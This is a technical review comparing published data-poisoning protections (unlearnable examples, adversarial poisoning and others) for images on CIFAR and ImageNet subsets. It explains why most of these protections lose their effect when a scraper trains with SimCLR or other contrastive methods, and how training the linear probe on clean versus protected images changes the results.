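# Whether data protections built against supervised training also work against SimCLR and other contrastive learning

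## Protected images, SimCLR and the linear probe

An availability attack adds faint noise to training images so that a model trained on them does badly on ordinary images. Early work treated such attacks as a threat to machine learning. Much recent work offers them as data protection. A person or company adds the noise before putting pictures online. The pictures look the same to people, but a classifier trained on scraped copies performs poorly.

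Researchers designed most of these attacks against supervised training, where a network learns from images and labels together, so the protection may not work against a scraper who trains another way. SimCLR, which a team at Google published in 2020, trains an encoder (a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its features) without labels. It is a form of contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to give two altered views of the same image similar features and different images different features. The scraper then fits a linear classifier on those features and needs labels only for this step.

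Protections built against supervised training mostly do not work against SimCLR. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) tested thirteen protections that do not use a contrastive loss on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Ten of them left a SimCLR model with a ResNet-18 encoder at 86% accuracy or better, compared with 91.3% without protection. The other three, two versions of adversarial poisoning and a closely related method, reduced accuracy to between 37 and 48%. In those experiments, however, the linear classifier was also trained on protected images. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) used a classifier trained on clean images and found adversarial poisoning mostly ineffective against SimCLR.

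### Who adds the noise and who trains

The data publisher holds the original images and protects them before release. The data collector gathers the protected images and trains on them without permission. Papers differ in which of the two they treat as the attacker. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) calls the publisher the defender, while *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) calls the publisher the poisoner and the collector the victim.

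The publisher gets one chance. It adds a noise pattern $\delta$ to each image $x$, leaves the labels alone, and cannot change the images after release. It does not know which network the collector will choose or how the collector will train it. The noise also has to be hard to see, and the usual limit is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \frac{8}{255}.$$

An image file stores the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel as a number from 0 to 255. Under the limit, each number can change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so the publisher has 3,072 numbers to adjust.

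In the standard experiment, the publisher protects every training image. This favors the publisher because real collectors can often find some unprotected images too. Fowl and colleagues justify the assumption with the example of a social media company, which could process every upload before showing it. They also trained models on mixtures of clean and protected images. These models did about as well as models trained on only the clean images, so the protected images neither helped nor hurt training.

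Wang and colleagues assume that the collector has the protected images and their labels. They consider this reasonable because a collector can crawl pictures from known accounts, or steal a dataset and annotate it. The collector also chooses everything else, including the network, image augmentations and training method. Wang and colleagues therefore judge a protection by its worst case, which is the higher of the accuracies a collector can get from supervised and contrastive training. For example, a protection that holds a supervised model to 10% accuracy and a SimCLR model to 89% scores 89%.

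Accuracy here always means accuracy on clean test images. A model can do very well on protected images by relying on the added noise, but that doesn't help a collector who wants it to work on ordinary photographs.

### Two supervised attacks

Two attacks come up throughout the literature, and they push the training loss in opposite directions.

Huang and colleagues introduced unlearnable examples, UE for short. Write $f_\theta$ for a classifier with parameters $\theta$, $y$ for the label of image $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the right label. UE solves

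$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad \epsilon = 8/255.$$

The classifier and the noise are both adjusted to lower the same loss. The publisher trains the classifier for a few steps on the noisy images, then freezes it and updates the noise, and repeats. The noise updates use projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and clips the result to within 8/255 of the original. The publisher stops once the classifier's error on the noisy images falls below a set threshold. Huang and colleagues keep the number of classifier steps between noise updates small, presumably because once the classifier has learned the images, there is little error left for the noise to remove.

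A network learns from its errors, so if the noise has already brought the loss on an image close to zero, the collector's network has almost no error left from which to learn what the picture shows. The noise can be sample-wise, with a separate pattern for each image, or class-wise, with one pattern shared by all images of a class. A class-wise pattern identifies the label, so a network can learn the pattern instead of the object. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 (a fairly small and very common image network), sample-wise UE noise cut supervised test accuracy from about 95% to 19.9%, and class-wise noise cut it to 16.4%.

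Adversarial poisoning, or AP, comes from Fowl and colleagues. They begin with what a publisher would ideally want, which is noise that maximises the loss on clean data after the collector has finished training:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big).$$

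Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean images, and $\theta(\delta)$ are the parameters that the collector would end up with. Nobody can solve this directly for a neural network, because a single update of the noise would require differentiating through an entire training run. Fowl and colleagues therefore replace it with something much simpler. They train one classifier on clean data, freeze its parameters $\theta^*$, and attack that classifier:

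$$\text{UT-AP:}\quad \max_{\delta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i\big)$$

$$\text{T-AP:}\quad \min_{\delta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\big)$$

The limit on $\delta$ is the same as before. The untargeted version, UT-AP, pushes each image away from its own class in any direction. The targeted version, T-AP, pushes it toward a chosen wrong class $g(y)$, where $g$ maps every label to a different one. Wang and colleagues shift each label by a fixed number, so all airplane images, for example, move toward the car class. The published images keep their original labels.

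Noise crafted with 250 steps of PGD lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25% when untargeted and to 7.25% when targeted. Both are below the 10% that guessing would give, so the networks had learned something systematically wrong. Random noise of the same size only lowered accuracy to 90.52%, so the mere presence of noise was not the cause. Fowl and colleagues also relabelled each perturbed image with the wrong class that the crafting network assigned to it, and a model trained on this relabelled set did almost as well on clean images as one trained on clean data. The noise evidently carries real features of other classes, so a collector who trains on the perturbed images with their original labels is in effect training on mislabelled data.

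A few months earlier, Huang and colleagues had reported that sample-wise error-maximising noise of this kind could not stop a network from learning. They used 20 PGD steps, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250 and also applied random image augmentations while crafting the noise, which may explain much of the difference. Methods that share a short name in this field can differ enough in implementation to reverse the finding.

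UE noise makes the correct label easy to predict, while AP noise adds features of a wrong class. Neither method's objective includes a contrastive loss, and the publisher needs labels to compute either one.

### One attack, several names

Papers use different abbreviations for the same attacks. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) uses EM for error-minimising noise, which others abbreviate as UE, and TAP for targeted adversarial poisoning, which others abbreviate as T-AP. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to remove protective noise, also uses EM and TAP, along with LSP for linearly separable perturbations. These are class-wise patterns that are made without training any network and that a simple linear classifier could tell apart. Wang, Zhu and Gao list this attack as SN.

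| Name used here | Other names | How the publisher makes the noise | Current class |
|---|---|---|---|
| UE | EM | Lowers the supervised loss, updating noise and classifier in turn | Error-minimising |
| AP (T-AP, UT-AP) | TAP, mostly for T-AP | Attacks a frozen classifier trained on clean data | Error-maximising |
| LSP | SN | Draws separable patterns for the classes, with no gradients | Shortcut |

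The three classes of protection in the last column come from *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works on keeping data out of models or removing it afterwards. Error-based methods raise or lower a training loss. Distribution-based methods, mostly shortcuts, add simple patterns without using gradients. Representation-based methods change an image's features, moving them either away from the original's or toward another image's.

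Zhang and colleagues class T-AP as an error-maximising attack, even though its formula contains a minimum, because lowering the loss for a wrong label raises the error on the right one. Their general formula for the class also has the classifier training on the perturbed images while the noise changes, which AP does not do. The classes are therefore best read as describing an attack's aim. They are also a poor guide to how well an attack works against SimCLR. UE and its later variant AUE are both error-minimising, but UE has very little effect on SimCLR, while AUE works against contrastive training too.

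### How SimCLR trains an encoder

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR as a loop over batches of unlabelled images.

1. Take a batch of $N$ images and make two random views of each, $2N$ views in all. A view is a random crop, enlarged back to full size and sometimes mirrored, with randomly distorted colours. On large images SimCLR also blurs some views; on CIFAR-10 it leaves the blur out.
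2. Pass every view through the encoder $f$ to get its features $h$. Chen and colleagues mostly used a ResNet-50, a larger relative of the ResNet-18 in most work on protected images.
3. Pass $h$ through the projection head $g$, a small network with one hidden layer, to get a shorter vector $z$.
4. Compute a loss on the $z$ vectors and update $f$ and $g$ to lower it.
5. When training ends, throw $g$ away and keep $f$.

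For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1,\,k\ne i}^{2N}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau\big)}.$$

The similarity $\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=u^\top v/(\|u\|\|v\|)$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and ranges from $-1$ to 1. SimCLR averages the loss over all such pairs, taking each in both orders. Chen and colleagues named this loss NT-Xent, but papers on protected images usually call it InfoNCE.

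The formula measures how well the model identifies which of the other $2N-1$ views in the batch comes from the same image as view $i$. The loss is small when that view is much more similar to view $i$ than the remaining $2(N-1)$ views, called negatives, are. A batch of 8,192 images gives each view 16,382 negatives. The formula uses no labels, so two photographs of cats count as negatives for each other, just as photographs of a cat and a truck do.

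The temperature $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Suppose the true partner has similarity 0.9 and the only negative has similarity 0.1. At $\tau=0.5$ the loss is about 0.18, and training keeps pulling the pair together. At $\tau=0.1$ it is about 0.0003, so this pair barely changes the encoder, which learns mainly from negatives that are hard to tell from the partner. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best of the three values they tried (0.1, 0.5 and 1) when they trained to convergence.

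Strong augmentation is essential to SimCLR. Chen and colleagues suspect that with cropping alone, a network can match two views by colour without learning anything about objects, because crops of one photograph tend to have similar colour histograms. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut. Contrastive training therefore has shortcuts too, but they have to distinguish individual images, whereas supervised shortcuts only have to distinguish classes.

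Discarding the projection head makes the linear probe much more accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a linear classifier on $h$ beat one on $z$ by more than ten percentage points. The loss pushes the network to leave out of $z$ whatever the augmentations change, such as colour and orientation. Some of that information is useful for recognising objects, and $h$, the layer before the head, keeps more of it.

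Studies of protected images usually test a few related methods next to SimCLR:

- MoCo, which He, Fan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, keeps a queue of negatives from recent batches and encodes them with a slowly updated copy of the encoder.
- BYOL, from Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, drops negatives and trains one network to predict the features that a second, slowly updated network gives to another view of the image.
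- SimSiam, from Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, uses neither negatives nor a slowly updated copy, and passes the training gradient through only one of the two views at a time.

BYOL and SimSiam are only loosely contrastive, since neither explicitly pushes different images apart. The literature on protected images still groups them with contrastive methods such as SimCLR.

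### From features to a classifier

A trained encoder outputs features, not class names. To measure how good the features are, researchers freeze the encoder and train a single linear layer on top, called a linear probe. For an image $x$ with features $f(x)$, the probe predicts the class $c$ with the highest score $w_c^\top f(x)+b_c$, and training changes only the weights $w_c$ and offsets $b_c$. If the probe gets high accuracy, flat boundaries must be able to separate the classes in the encoder's features. Below, SimCLR accuracy means the accuracy on clean test images of a linear probe trained on a SimCLR encoder.

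The probe is trained on labelled images, which can be protected or clean. Wang and colleagues train it on protected images because they assume the collector has no others. He, Zha and Katabi train it on clean images, as when a collector takes an encoder trained on scraped pictures and applies it to a separate labelled task.

Probe accuracy is a single number. To see how the features themselves are laid out, many authors turn to two measures from Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. The setting is features scaled to length 1, so that they lie on the surface of a sphere. Alignment is the average distance between the features of two views of one image:

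$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x^+)}\big[\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|_2^{\alpha}\big],\qquad \alpha>0.$$

Uniformity measures how evenly the features of different images spread over the sphere:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[e^{-t\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2^{2}}\big],\qquad t>0.$$

In the first formula, $x$ and $x^+$ are two views of the same image, and in the second, $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the data. Lower values are better for both. An encoder that sends every image to the same point produces useless features. Its alignment is 0, which is perfect, but its uniformity is also 0, which is the worst possible value. Uniformity becomes more negative as features spread out.

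Wang and Isola proved that the contrastive loss rewards exactly these two properties. As the number $M$ of negatives grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,x^+)}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[e^{f(x')^\top f(x)/\tau}\big]\Big].$$

Only perfect alignment minimises the first term, and a perfectly even spread minimises the second if some encoder can achieve it. On a finite dataset, no encoder can achieve both, because perfect alignment maps all the views of an image to one point and leaves gaps between the points. In practice, training produces a compromise between alignment and even spread.

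Wang and colleagues take an encoder trained on protected images and compute alignment and uniformity, with $\alpha=2$ and $t=2$, on both the clean images and the protected ones. The differences between the two sets are the alignment gap and the uniformity gap. If the gaps are near zero, the encoder arranges clean and protected images in much the same way, and a probe trained on protected features will probably work on clean ones. If the gaps are large, the probe may have learned boundaries in a region of the sphere where clean images do not fall.

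### How to read the accuracies

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing gives 10%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, it gives 1%.

The accuracy a model can reach on clean images depends on the training method. On clean CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, SimCLR reached 91.3% in Wang, Zhu and Gao's experiments and 91.8% in He, Zha and Katabi's. MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam reached between 90.7% and 92.3% in the same two papers. Supervised training on clean CIFAR-10 gives about 94 to 95%. A SimCLR model that reaches 89% on protected images has therefore lost only two or three points to the protection, even though it is six points below a good supervised model. Part of that six-point gap is due to network size, since the original SimCLR, with a larger ResNet-50, reached 94.0% on CIFAR-10, against 95.1% for its supervised counterpart.

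A small drop in SimCLR's accuracy is weak evidence that a protection works. When He, Zha and Katabi added random noise within the 8/255 limit, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.8% to 90.4%, so a protection that lowers it by a point or two has done roughly what random noise would. On CIFAR-100 the same noise lowered accuracy by five points, from 63.6% to 58.5%, so a protection should have to cause a larger drop there to count as effective.

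Baseline accuracy also varies between papers, sometimes by more than the effect being measured. Wang, Zhu and Gao reported 61.8% accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR on clean images from ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, while He, Zha and Katabi reported 69.3%. Accuracy on protected images therefore means little unless it is compared with the clean accuracy from the same paper.

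## How accurate SimCLR is on images protected against supervised training

The widest comparison comes from Wang and colleagues. For each attack, they protected all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet-18 encoder on them with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs. They also trained the linear probe on protected images.

The table gives SimCLR's accuracy for the thirteen attacks that do not use a contrastive loss. Three of them (REM, EntF and HYPO) target adversarial training, in which the collector perturbs every image during training to raise the loss, so the classifier learns to resist small amounts of noise.

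| Attack | How the publisher makes the noise | SimCLR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 91.3 |
| SN, also called LSP | Draws separable patterns for the classes | 90.6 |
| UE | Lowers the supervised loss, updating noise and classifier in turn | 89.0 |
| AR (autoregressive) | Computes each noise value from its neighbours, with a different rule for each class | 88.8 |
| GUE (game-theoretic) | Treats publisher and collector as players in a game and solves for the publisher's best move | 88.8 |
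| REM (robust error-minimising) | Makes UE noise against a classifier under adversarial training | 88.6 |
| EntF (entangled features) | Mixes the features of different classes | 87.5 |
| NTGA (neural tangent) | Approximates the collector's training with a formula and raises the predicted error on clean images | 86.9 |
| HYPO (hypocritical) | Lowers the loss of a classifier trained beforehand | 86.9 |
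| OPS (one-pixel shortcut) | Recolours one pixel, in the same way for a whole class | 86.7 |
| DC (deep confuse) | Trains an autoencoder, a network that outputs images, to generate the noise | 86.1 |
| T-AP | Pushes each image toward a wrong class | 48.4 |
| UT-AP | Pushes each image away from its own class | 41.5 |
| SEP (self-ensemble protection) | Does adversarial poisoning against many snapshots of one classifier | 37.3 |

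Ten of the thirteen attacks lower SimCLR's accuracy by 0.7 to 5.2 percentage points. With UE, for example, the model misclassifies about 110 of every 1,000 test images instead of 87.

Several of these attacks greatly reduce accuracy when the collector trains with labels. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a supervised ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 24.2% with UE, 23.1% with NTGA, 22.9% with REM, 17.4% with AR and 12.0% with GUE. A collector facing any of these five attacks can therefore get between 87 and 89% by switching to SimCLR, without removing the noise or knowing which attack the publisher used.

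In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, an ordinary supervised model still reached 92.0% accuracy on EntF images, so SimCLR's 87.5% doesn't show that it gets around the protection. EntF is designed to work against adversarial training, where it lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 75.7% with perturbations of up to 8/255.

An attack's strength against supervised training is a poor predictor of its strength against SimCLR. Supervised models reach half the accuracy on GUE that they reach on UE, yet SimCLR's accuracy on the two is within 0.2 points. NTGA is about as strong as UE against supervised training but lowers SimCLR's accuracy by roughly two points more. It also seems to matter little whether the publisher tries to lower the collector's training loss or to raise the error on clean images. DC and NTGA, like adversarial poisoning, aim to raise that error, and SimCLR still reaches 86 to 87%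 accuracy on images protected with DC or NTGA.

The three effective attacks all make classifiers that the publisher has already trained misclassify the images. SEP refines AP by saving copies of one classifier at different points in its training and attacking them together. It was the strongest of the thirteen attacks against SimCLR, and it also held a supervised model to 2.3% accuracy, well below chance.

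### UE and adversarial poisoning across papers

Other researchers have repeated the tests of UE, and their results agree closely. He et al. trained the probe on clean images, while Styborski, Lyu and colleagues trained it on protected images in *Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense* (2024). Both teams used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 encoder.

| Source | Probe | No protection (%) | UE (%) | AP (%) |
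|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Protected | 91.3 | 89.0 | 48.4 (T-AP), 41.5 (UT-AP) |
| Styborski and colleagues | Protected | 90.6 | 88.5 | 75.8 |
| He and colleagues | Clean | 91.8 | 91.3 | 81.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Not named | 91.7 | 89.5 | |

UE lowers SimCLR's accuracy by about two points when the probe is trained on protected images and by half a point when it is trained on clean ones. The 2026 figures are slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because Zhu and Gao worked on both that paper and the 2024 comparison, and the 2026 table doesn't name its dataset, although the clean accuracy is typical of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Even without those figures, three groups found almost the same result.

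With a clean probe, UE reduced SimCLR's accuracy less than the random noise that He and colleagues used as a control, which left accuracy at 90.4%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the result gives no evidence that UE's optimisation helps against SimCLR.

Styborski and colleagues also tested three more of the attacks from the first table. SimCLR reached 86.7% with REM, 87.8% with OPS and 88.9% with LSP, while supervised models trained on the same images reached 19 to 27%. The SimCLR results are all within two points of the earlier figures, although the LSP noise was twice as strong in these tests (16/255). *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) compared existing attacks across several learning algorithms and likewise found that they lose much of their effect when the collector uses a different algorithm from the one the publisher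 expected.

Results for AP differ between papers. In tests by He and colleagues, SimCLR reached 81.5% accuracy on AP-protected images, while a supervised model reached 8.7%. Wang and colleagues report much lower accuracy for SimCLR, which would make AP one of the better protections available.

The choice of probe explains much of this. When Wang and colleagues replaced their protected probe with a clean one, accuracy on AP and SEP images rose, because the encoder had kept useful information that the protected probe could not use on clean images. Even with a clean probe, AP lowered SimCLR's accuracy by ten points, compared with 1.4 for random noise.

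The probe can't be the whole explanation, because Styborski and colleagues also used a protected probe and still got 75.8%. They trained SimCLR for 400 passes through the data instead of 1,000, with a temperature of 0.2 instead of 0.5. They also included Gaussian blur among the augmentations, while Wang and colleagues left it out of their main CIFAR-10 experiments, as the original SimCLR did on CIFAR-10.

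Blur is probably the main reason. When Wang and colleagues tried it separately as a countermeasure, accuracy on T-AP images rose from 48.4% to 75.5%, almost exactly the accuracy Styborski and colleagues found. Nobody seems to have directly tested this explanation, and the match may be partly luck, since the two groups also differed in other settings.

The higher figure matters more to a publisher because the collector picks the augmentations, and blurring some of the training views is a routine choice that takes no knowledge of the attack. On CIFAR-10, a publisher who relies on AP should expect a collector with only protected images to reach about 76% accuracy, and one who also has clean images for the probe to reach about 82%. Both are serious losses compared with 91%, but the data is still useful to the collector.

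### Other contrastive methods and larger images

A collector who avoids supervised training can use methods other than SimCLR. Wang and colleagues also ran the adversarial attacks against MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam on four datasets, always with a ResNet-18 and a protected probe. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64 images, and the version of Mini-ImageNet they used has 100 classes of 84-by-84 images. All figures are percentages.

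| Dataset | Attack | Supervised | SimCLR | SimSiam | MoCo | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 95.5 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 92.3 |
| | T-AP | 9.5 | 48.4 | 51.1 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| | UT-AP | 9.6 | 41.5 | 42.8 | 31.5 | 44.0 |
| | SEP | 2.3 | 37.3 | 36.7 | 35.8 | 42.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 77.4 | 63.9 | 64.4 | 67.9 | 63.7 |
| | T-AP | 3.2 | 25.6 | 28.8 | 26.6 | 26.1 |
| | UT-AP | 42.7 | 11.1 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
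| | SEP | 2.4 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | None | 53.5 | 39.6 | 42.4 | 43.3 | 33.9 |
| | T-AP | 11.3 | 32.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 | 27.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet | None | 66.2 | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.6 | 48.7 |
| | T-AP | 11.5 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 44.0 |

On any one dataset, the choice of contrastive method makes little difference. All four methods reach between 48 and 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 protected with T-AP, and between 36 and 43% with SEP. Accuracy varies most with UT-AP, from 31.5% for MoCo to 44.0% for BYOL. The small differences suggest that the noise interferes with something the four methods share, and that a collector gains only a few points by trying them all.

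The clean-probe results for MoCo and BYOL on CIFAR-10 are similar to SimCLR's. He et al. found that with AP, accuracy was 80.3% for MoCo and 78.6% for BYOL. With UE, it was 90.9% and 91.6%, slightly higher than with random noise (90.1% and 90.7%).

UT-AP was designed to protect against supervised training, yet on CIFAR-100 the supervised model reached 42.7% accuracy and SimCLR only 11.1%. A collector who switched from supervised training to SimCLR would lose about three quarters of the accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe the generation of untargeted noise as unstable, so the 42.7% may be due to a poor batch of noise rather than to the method itself. Either way, the publisher has to judge the protection by the higher figure. SEP is much safer by that measure, because no method in the table exceeds 28.4% against it on CIFAR-100.

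Adversarial poisoning is much weaker on larger images. T-AP lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 6.4 points on Mini-ImageNet and 6.8 on Tiny-ImageNet, and the accuracy of the other three learning methods by 4.7 to 8.6. SimCLR kept 88% of its clean accuracy on Mini-ImageNet and 83% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 53% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100.

The number of classes cannot explain this, since CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet both have 100 classes with 500 training images per class. The obvious difference is image size, but the photographs also differ, and Wang and colleagues adapted the first part of the network for the small CIFAR images, so the experiment does not isolate a cause. It does show that results for AP on CIFAR-10 are a poor guide to results on ordinary photographs. Supervised accuracy with T-AP stayed below 12% on both of the larger datasets, so the noise still worked against supervised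 training.

### ImageNet-100

Styborski and colleagues argue that self-supervised learning, which includes contrastive learning, often does badly on protected data, and that earlier studies missed this because they looked mostly at CIFAR-10. Their main evidence comes from experiments on ImageNet-100 that used full-size photographs cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, a ResNet-18 encoder and a protected probe. For four attacks, they protected all 130,000 training images.

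| Attack | Supervised (%) | SimCLR (%) | MoCo (%) | SimSiam (%) | BYOL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 70.7 | 75.3 |
| REM | 14.2 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| OPS | 51.0 | 62.2 | 68.0 | 64.5 | 69.0 |
| LSP, at 16/255 | 6.6 | 62.1 | 67.1 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| CUDA | 6.1 | 26.1 | 29.8 | 27.6 | 31.4 |

The pattern from CIFAR-10 mostly holds for REM, OPS and LSP. SimCLR loses 6 to 9 points of accuracy, more than on CIFAR-10, but it still reaches 62.1% on LSP images, compared with 6.6% for supervised training. MoCo and BYOL do better than SimCLR on all three attacks, largely because they also do better on clean images.

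CUDA (convolution-based unlearnable datasets) is an exception. It filters the images of each class with a blur specific to that class, so the change affects the whole image and is not limited to 8/255. Styborski and colleagues found that it lowered SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.6% to 66.6%. On ImageNet-100, accuracy fell by 45 points. The attack uses no contrastive loss and no trained network, and the 2024 comparison of thirteen attacks did not include it.

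When Styborski and colleagues plotted the encoder's features in two dimensions, the clean images formed a cluster separate from the CUDA images. A probe trained on CUDA images would therefore learn little about where the clean classes lie. A probe trained on clean images might be considerably more accurate, which would make CUDA less useful to a publisher whose pictures are used to train a general-purpose encoder.

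These results don't depend on fitting a linear classifier. The same researchers also classified each clean test image by a vote among its 20 nearest neighbours in feature space, drawn from about 10,000 protected images. SimCLR's accuracy was 56.5% without protection, 53.3% with REM, 51.2% with OPS, 47.4% with LSP and 24.0% with CUDA, the same order as with the linear classifier.

Their results for UE and AP on ImageNet-100 are harder to interpret. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 50.0% with UE and 41.8% with AP, but part of that drop comes from training on fewer images, which would lower accuracy even if the images were clean. Generating the noise for these two attacks takes so long on large images that they protected only a fifth of the dataset and trained on those 26,000 images alone.

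Comparing the two attacks is fairer because both training sets were equally small. SimCLR's accuracy was about eight points lower with AP than with UE, and the other three methods' accuracy was four to eight points lower. Supervised models trained on the same small sets reached 6.3% accuracy with UE and 8.2% with AP, so changing the training method still helped the collector a great deal.

This weakens the general claim that self-supervised learning does badly on protected photographs. SimCLR averaged 46.1% accuracy on ImageNet-100 across seven attacks, compared with 71.0% without protection. However, three of the seven attacks used small training sets, and one of those three also used SimCLR's own loss. Of the four attacks on the full dataset, only CUDA brings SimCLR close to failure.

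All of these contrastive results come from ResNet-18 encoders, and the largest dataset is ImageNet-100. Zhu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10, but they used labels. Its accuracy was 27.4% with UE and 24.2% with AP, compared with 90.9% on clean images, even though the publisher had made the noise with a ResNet-18. The experiment shows that a collector does not get around these protections by changing the network, but it does not test how well a transformer would learn from the same images without labels.

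## Why it matters whether the linear probe is trained on clean or protected images

SimCLR produces a classifier in two rounds of training, first the encoder and then the linear probe, and the noise can do harm in either one. It can damage the encoder, so that the features of cats and trucks no longer differ. It can also leave the encoder intact but cause the probe to learn a rule that works on protected images and fails on clean ones. Accuracy on clean images is low in both cases. Training a new probe on clean images distinguishes the two cases, because a new probe can replace a bad rule but can't restore information that the encoder has lost.

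### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an encoder gives only two numbers for each image, and the data has two equally common classes, cats and trucks. The features of each group of images lie within half a unit of these centres:

| | Cats | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Protected images | (4, 2) | (0, 2) |

On clean images, the second number is about 3 for cats and about 1 for trucks, so it separates the classes. The noise shifts the cats by (+3, −1) and the trucks by (−1, +1), so on protected images the second number is about 2 for both classes and only the first number differs.

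A probe trained on the protected images puts its boundary halfway between the two protected centres, so it labels an image a cat if the first number is above 2. This rule is correct for every protected image. But clean cats and clean trucks both have a first number near 1, so the probe labels all of them trucks. Its accuracy on clean images is 50%, no better than guessing.

If we keep the same encoder but refit the probe on clean images, the new rule labels an image a cat when the second number is above 2, and it gets every clean image right. The encoder's output already contained the information needed to classify them. If the encoder had given clean cats and clean trucks the same numbers, no probe could have told them apart.

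The collector can keep the protected images and still get a good rule. The two numbers add up to about 4 for clean cats, 6 for protected cats, and 2 for both groups of trucks, so labelling an image a cat when the sum is above 3 works for all four groups. Training the probe only on protected images doesn't favor this rule, but including some clean images would.

### Where adversarial poisoning does its damage

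SimCLR trained on AP images reaches 81.5% accuracy when the linear probe is trained on clean images, as in He and colleagues, but only 48.4% (T-AP) or 41.5% (UT-AP) when the probe is trained on protected images, as in Wang and colleagues. AP seems to lower accuracy by about ten points because the encoder learns less useful information. The other 33 to 40 points are lost because a probe fitted to protected features works badly on clean ones.

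This explanation is based on a comparison between two papers, but it is supported by the clean probe that Wang and colleagues tried on their own encoders. The clean probe raised accuracy for AP and SEP, and also for AUE and AAP, the versions of UE and AP that they designed to also work against SimCLR. It made little difference for CP and TUE, which make noise by lowering a contrastive loss.

They conclude that noise made with a supervised loss leaves useful information in the features of clean images, while noise made with a contrastive loss disrupts the encoder itself. The figures for CP in the two papers fit this: SimCLR reached 44.9% with a probe trained on clean images and 38.7% with one trained on protected images, a difference of only about six points.

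The two papers' training settings can't explain much of the disagreement over AP, because they are nearly identical. Both groups trained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs in batches of 512, with the same learning rate and a temperature of 0.5, and trained the probe for 100 epochs. Blur is also an unlikely cause, because He and colleagues list only cropping, flipping and colour changes as augmentations.

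He and colleagues don't specify whether their AP noise was targeted or untargeted, and the two groups may have generated it with different settings. Some of the 33 to 40 points could come from such differences in the noise.

The same test works for supervised networks, whose last layer is also a linear classifier. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, trained a ResNet-18 with labels on protected CIFAR-10 images. They then froze everything except the last layer and refitted that layer on 5,000 clean images, a tenth of the training set. They repeated this with the network from each training epoch and reported the best result, which slightly overstates how well the collector would do. For comparison, they also fitted the last layer of an untrained network with random weights.

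| Protection during supervised training | Accuracy after refitting the last layer (%) |
|---|---|
| T-AP | 70.0 |
| AR | 58.7 |
| NTGA | 57.1 |
| OPS | 47.7 |
| LSP | 43.3 |
| REM | 41.0 |
| UE, sample-wise | 39.6 |
| UE, class-wise | 34.1 |
| No training (random weights) | 36.0 |

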